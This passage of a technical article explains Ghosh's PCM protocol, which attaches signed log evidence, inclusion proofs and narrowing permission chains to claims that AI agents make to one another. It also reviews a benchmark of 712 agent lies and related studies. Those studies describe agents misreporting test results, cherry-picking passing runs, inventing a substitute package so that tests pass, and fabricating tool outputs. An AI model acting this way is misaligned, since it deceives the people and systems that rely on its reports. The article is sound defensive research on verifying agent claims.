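If A had run the tests itself, the log would contain only A's word that they passed. The signer labels such results T1 and the executor's results T2. It bases the label on which program delivered the result, so A gains nothing by writing "T2" in its own report. For the claim about the tests, the three marks mean the following:

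- Proven: the executor ran exactly the command that A names and reported success.
- Unproven: A attached no evidence, or only its own report.
- Failed: the executor reported a failure, the records don't match the log, or the command can't show what A claims. For example, "pytest || true" reports success whether or not the tests pass.

B must not act on a message that contains a failed claim, and should treat an unproven claim as nothing more than A's word.

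Approvals need an extra check because agents choose the names of their own actions. A could propose to read a file, name that action "refund-81-approved", and truthfully report that Alice approved it. B's software therefore looks for three linked records: the action A proposed, the signer's question to Alice, and Alice's answer. It can then compare the approved action with the request in the message. Ghosh made this comparison part of the protocol after a test in which a receiver accepted Alice's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one.

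In the expense example, this check covers all the causes of a false report that a signature doesn't rule out. A poisoned receipt can make A assert that the manager approved, but neither the receipt nor a misaligned A can put the manager's answer into the log. If A mistakenly matched the manager's approval to the wrong claim, the comparison shows the mismatch. However, the manager has to answer through the signer. If the manager approves in person instead, the log has no record of it, and A's true report remains unproven.

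### How a log proves that it contains a record

B can check a record without a copy of the whole log. PCM borrows its log format from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The log is append-only, so the signer can add records but can't change or remove old ones without detection.

Suppose the log contains eight records, numbered 0 to 7. The signer computes a hash of each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. It signs the root together with the number of records, which makes a checkpoint. To prove that record 5 is in the log, the signer supplies three hashes: h₄ for record 4, h₆₇ for records 6 and 7, and h₀₁₂₃ for the first four records. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two items, B computes

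h₅ = H(record 5)
h₄₅ = H(h₄ ‖ h₅)
h₄₅₆₇ = H(h₄₅ ‖ h₆₇)
root = H(h₀₁₂₃ ‖ h₄₅₆₇)

and compares the result with the signed root. Had A changed a single character of record 5, B would get a different root. The three supplied hashes are an inclusion proof. Its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, so a log of a million records needs just 20 hashes.

A dishonest signer could still keep two logs and show a different one to each receiver, which is equivocation again. Independent witnesses, which are optional in PCM, can prevent this by countersigning a checkpoint only if it is consistent with every earlier checkpoint they have seen.

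The records hide the details of A's actions behind salted hashes, and A reveals only the details needed to support a claim. A message with one claim and its evidence is about 4 to 6 kilobytes, and B's software checks it in about a millisecond. A has to wait about a second after an action before a checkpoint covers it.

### Permissions that can only narrow

Alice can allow A to pass the permission on to another agent. No agent holds a key, so A has to ask the signer to sign the new permission. The signer does this only if the new permission is at least as strict as the old one in every respect. Suppose Alice's permission covers refunds of up to $200 on order 81 until 18:00, and A wants agent C to handle the refund.

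| What A requests for C | Signer's answer |
|---|---|
| up to $150 on order 81 until 17:30 | issues it |
| up to $250 on order 81 until 17:30 | refuses, because the amount is higher |
| up to $150 on any order until 17:30 | refuses, because the order restriction is missing |
| up to $150 on order 81 until 19:00 | refuses, because it lasts longer |

C may in turn pass on an even narrower permission if A's request allowed for that. If S₀ is the set of requests that Alice's permission allows and Sₙ is the set that the last permission in the chain allows, then

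Sₙ ⊆ … ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀.

B's software rechecks the whole chain instead of relying on the signer's check. When Ghosh simulated a faulty signer that issued 11 permissions it should have refused, the receiver's checks caught all of them.

The first permission in a chain must come from a person other than the agent that will use it, and it lasts at most 24 hours. The time limit matters because this version of PCM cannot revoke a permission early. None of the listed checks counts how often an agent has used a permission, so B's own software would have to keep a running total of the refunds.

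### A benchmark with 712 lies

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which were lies. Real software produced the messages by running test suites, fetching web pages, writing files and recording approvals. The lies included invented events, failures presented as successes, altered records, evidence from another agent's session, replayed messages, widened permissions and misleading spellings of web addresses. Ghosh labelled each message according to what had happened, without relying on any of the tested systems.

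A receiver using PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. For comparison, Ghosh tested plain A2A, which does not check message content, and built models of six deployed protocols.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | 712 |
| uAgents, with messages signed by the sender | 702 |
| Signed web requests with a check for replays | 682 |
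| SCITT, which proves that records are in a transparency log | 550 |
| Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's purchase mandates | 509 |
| AP2 purchase mandates | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and signed web requests together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

The three protocols together still let through 51.3% of the lies. SCITT can show that a record is genuine, but it has no rule for deciding whether the record supports the claim, so a sender can cite a genuine record of a failed test and say that the test passed. AP2 catches most lies about who authorised what, but 450 of the 712 lies concerned tests, websites and files, which its mandates don't cover.

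These results are better evidence for the basic idea than for the exact figures. Ghosh designed the protocol, wrote its main implementation and built the benchmark, including the list of ways to lie. The benchmark tested models of rival protocols based on their specifications, not the actual products. These models rejected some messages only because the messages lacked information that a real mandate would contain. Ghosh's best estimate is that a faithful version of AP2 would accept 553 lies. Most of the rivals were built for other purposes, so their scores largely reflect how many lies fell outside their scope. The comparison also left out two systems with aims closer to PCM's. Both record what agents do and check reports against those records.

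Ghosh also used the benchmark to improve the protocol. In an earlier round, a receiver using PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then fixed the rules behind 13 of those errors, added messages to test the fixes and reran the benchmark. The final result therefore doesn't show how PCM would handle tricks its designer hadn't thought of.

The 76 unproven lies are harmless only if B refuses to rely on them. If B acted on unproven claims, it would accept 86 lies, or 12% of the total. This is a risk if B runs on a model like Llama 4 Maverick, which acted on almost every unsigned claim. B's operator can avoid this risk by requiring proof of certain claims and having ordinary code reject messages that lack it.

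Strict checking can also reject honest messages. The protocol proved 76 of 78 honest claims in the test. In the other two, A had truthfully reported contacting a website, but the site returned "page not found". The executor logged this as an error, so B's software marked the claims as failed and rejected the messages.

### Old evidence and missing evidence

All 10 accepted lies relied on records that had once been accurate. In five cases, a test suite passed, then failed after somebody changed the code, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, an agent wrote a file twice and the sender cited the first version. The executor had recorded the pass and the first version, so B's software correctly confirmed that these events had happened, but it had no record of the later ones.

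The benchmark contained ten lies of this kind, and the receiver accepted all of them. The overall error rate of 1.4% therefore depends on how many such lies Ghosh chose to include. Outdated evidence might be much more common in a company where code and prices change every hour.

B can reduce the problem by limiting how old the evidence can be. It has to apply the limit to the oldest record attached to a claim, because A can always add newer ones. If B knows when the code last changed, it can reject any test result from before that time. For a file, B can compute the hash of its own copy and compare it with the hash in the record. If they match, the file hasn't changed since the record was made.

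A missing record is harder to deal with, because A chooses which records to attach. An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but not that A has attached every relevant record. Suppose a faulty program passes its tests one time in five, by luck. If A runs the tests ten times, it has an 89% chance of at least one pass, and it can send B that record without the failures. *CATP* (2026), a design for signed records of what an agent had permission to do, has a similar limit, because its receipts don't cover later entries or undisclosed logs.

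Ghosh plans to let a sender attach every record from the cited event up to the moment of sending. Each record would contain a hash of the one before it, and the signer would add the hash of the latest record to the message, so any gap would be visible. Each additional record would add about one kilobyte. The records would reveal a failure after the cited pass, but not one before it or anything that happened in another session.

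### When the records are true but the claim is not

A record can be complete and up to date and still not support the claim. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. Many of the agents had done genuine work. One passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place. Another reported that a new version was running and healthy, but the health check had examined the old version.

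Evidence for such claims has to identify what the agent tested or delivered. Ghosh proposes that the executor load a specific version of the code into a fresh folder that the agent can't write to, run the tests there and record the version. B can then check that it is about to use the same version.

A test can pass even when the agent has cheated. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to get. In all 16 runs without a rule against it, agents working in a system called SetupX invented a substitute package, and the tests passed. With an explicit rule in the prompt, they still did this in 15 of 24 runs. An independent executor would have truthfully recorded a pass each time. None of the 16 runs involved cheating in a simpler system where the agent also had a clear way to stop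 and report the problem.

A record that contains only "the call succeeded" is even less informative. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that a model given an explicit error, such as a timeout, almost never invented a result. When the tool reported success but withheld the requested value, the model stated a value anyway in up to about 46% of cases. PCM's current records also show only whether a call succeeded, not what it returned.

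Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, deals with this kind of error by comparing an agent's statements with receipts for its tool calls. The software that runs the agent signs the receipts, so the language model can't forge them. Basu reports that the system, NabaOS, detected 94.2% of references to invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts. It can check claims written in ordinary prose, while PCM accepts only four fixed types of claim: passed tests, approvals, contacted websites and written files. But checking a NabaOS receipt requires the secret key that signed it, so an agent at another company couldn't verify one independently.

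### Who controls the records

With PCM, B no longer has to trust A, but it must trust the signer and the executor. Anyone who steals the signer's key can send messages in the name of any agent the signer serves, issue permissions in Alice's name and create a false log. B can limit the damage by requiring witnesses, who would notice a rewritten log. But witnesses don't countersign messages or permissions, and they can't tell whether a new record is true.

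The executor can undermine the evidence by labelling an action wrongly. B's software uses the tool name in the record to decide whether a command could have run tests. If the executor logged a web request under the name of a command-line tool, a successful request could count as a passed test. Ghosh's specification forbids such labels, but B can't detect a violation from the message.

Trusting a signer within one company is reasonable if a separate team runs it on a separate machine. That trust is harder to justify when A belongs to another company, because that company probably also runs the signer and may profit from a false record.

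*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent calls should sign a receipt for the call. If agent A requests a refund from a payment service, the service signs a record of what it received and what it did. It then encrypts the record so that only A's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log. Neither A nor the company running it can forge the service's signature.

Figuera acknowledges several gaps. A service may collude with the company that runs the agent, and an agent that never calls a participating service leaves no receipts. The log's operator could also return ten receipts when there are twenty, and each of the ten would pass every check. To rule this out, the owner would have to download the whole log, compare several logs, or get a signed statement from the log that the answer is complete. The biggest obstacle is that services have no particular reason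 to issue receipts, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero.

PCM also can't pass a chain of permissions from one company's signer to another's, because the key that signed a message must be the same key that signed every permission attached to it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) addresses this case.

Suppose a shop's agent hires a delivery company's agent. In Liu and Yu's design, the delivery company's runtime, the software that runs the agent and releases its output, signs a hash of each output with a key the agent can't access. Both companies also sign a record of the delegation. If the delivery agent later reports that a parcel has arrived, the shop can prove which company released the report, and an investigator can confirm that the shop ordered the job.

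In simpler designs, only the company that receives a job signs the record, so a thief with the delivery company's key could make up jobs that the shop never ordered. Liu and Yu show that requiring the shop's signature prevents this, unless the thief also has the shop's key. However, the shop's agent can't delegate across companies when the shop's signing service is unavailable. The evidence adds little time; in a test with 30 tasks on one machine, each took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without any evidence.

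The design works only if the runtime signs what the agent really sent, the companies keep their keys secret, and the registry keeps impostors out. Even then, the evidence covers only what the agent said and who hired it, not whether the parcel has arrived. Liu and Yu intend their records for investigations after an incident, so the records help assign responsibility but don't help the shop decide whether to believe the message. To decide that, the shop would need something closer to PCM or Figuera's receipts, such as a record signed by the person who received the parcel.

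### Claims that no record can settle

This kind of evidence works best for past events that a program other than the agent can observe. The table lists claims an agent might make and the most that a trustworthy record could establish about each.

| Claim | What a record could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "The manager approved this $100 expense." | The manager answered yes to this request. | whether the manager read it carefully |
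| "I read all 40 files." | The agent opened every file. | whether it understood them |
| "There is no cheaper supplier." | The agent searched certain catalogues. | prices in other catalogues |
| "The parcel will arrive on Friday." | The carrier predicted Friday. | whether the prediction is right |
| "This change is safe." | A named reviewer judged it safe. | whether the reviewer was right |
| "I will use this address only for the delivery." | how the agent has used the address so far | what it will do next |

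A log can still help somewhat with forecasts. If the signer records a prediction when the agent makes it, the agent can't change it afterwards, and others can calculate how often the agent's predictions come true. That helps with future decisions, but B has to decide about Friday's parcel now.

For judgements and intentions, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes agreeing on the rules in advance. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip. The contract sets a budget of €2,000, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A separate program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is wrong.

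Whether a hotel suits a family is a matter of judgement, so the two sides choose an "expert" when they sign the contract. In the example, the expert is a particular language model that uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. Its rating counts as the truth under the contract, and the agent can't improve a low rating by asking again. The proof shows that the expert gave the hotel at least 7 points. If a hotel has posted flattering photos and fake reviews, the expert may rate it too highly, and the proof will still be valid.

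The contract doesn't require the agent to have good intentions. In the example, the agent wants to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel's rating is 5, so the program would block the booking whatever the agent's reasons. If the rating were 7, the agent could book the hotel for the commission, even if a better one were available for the same price.
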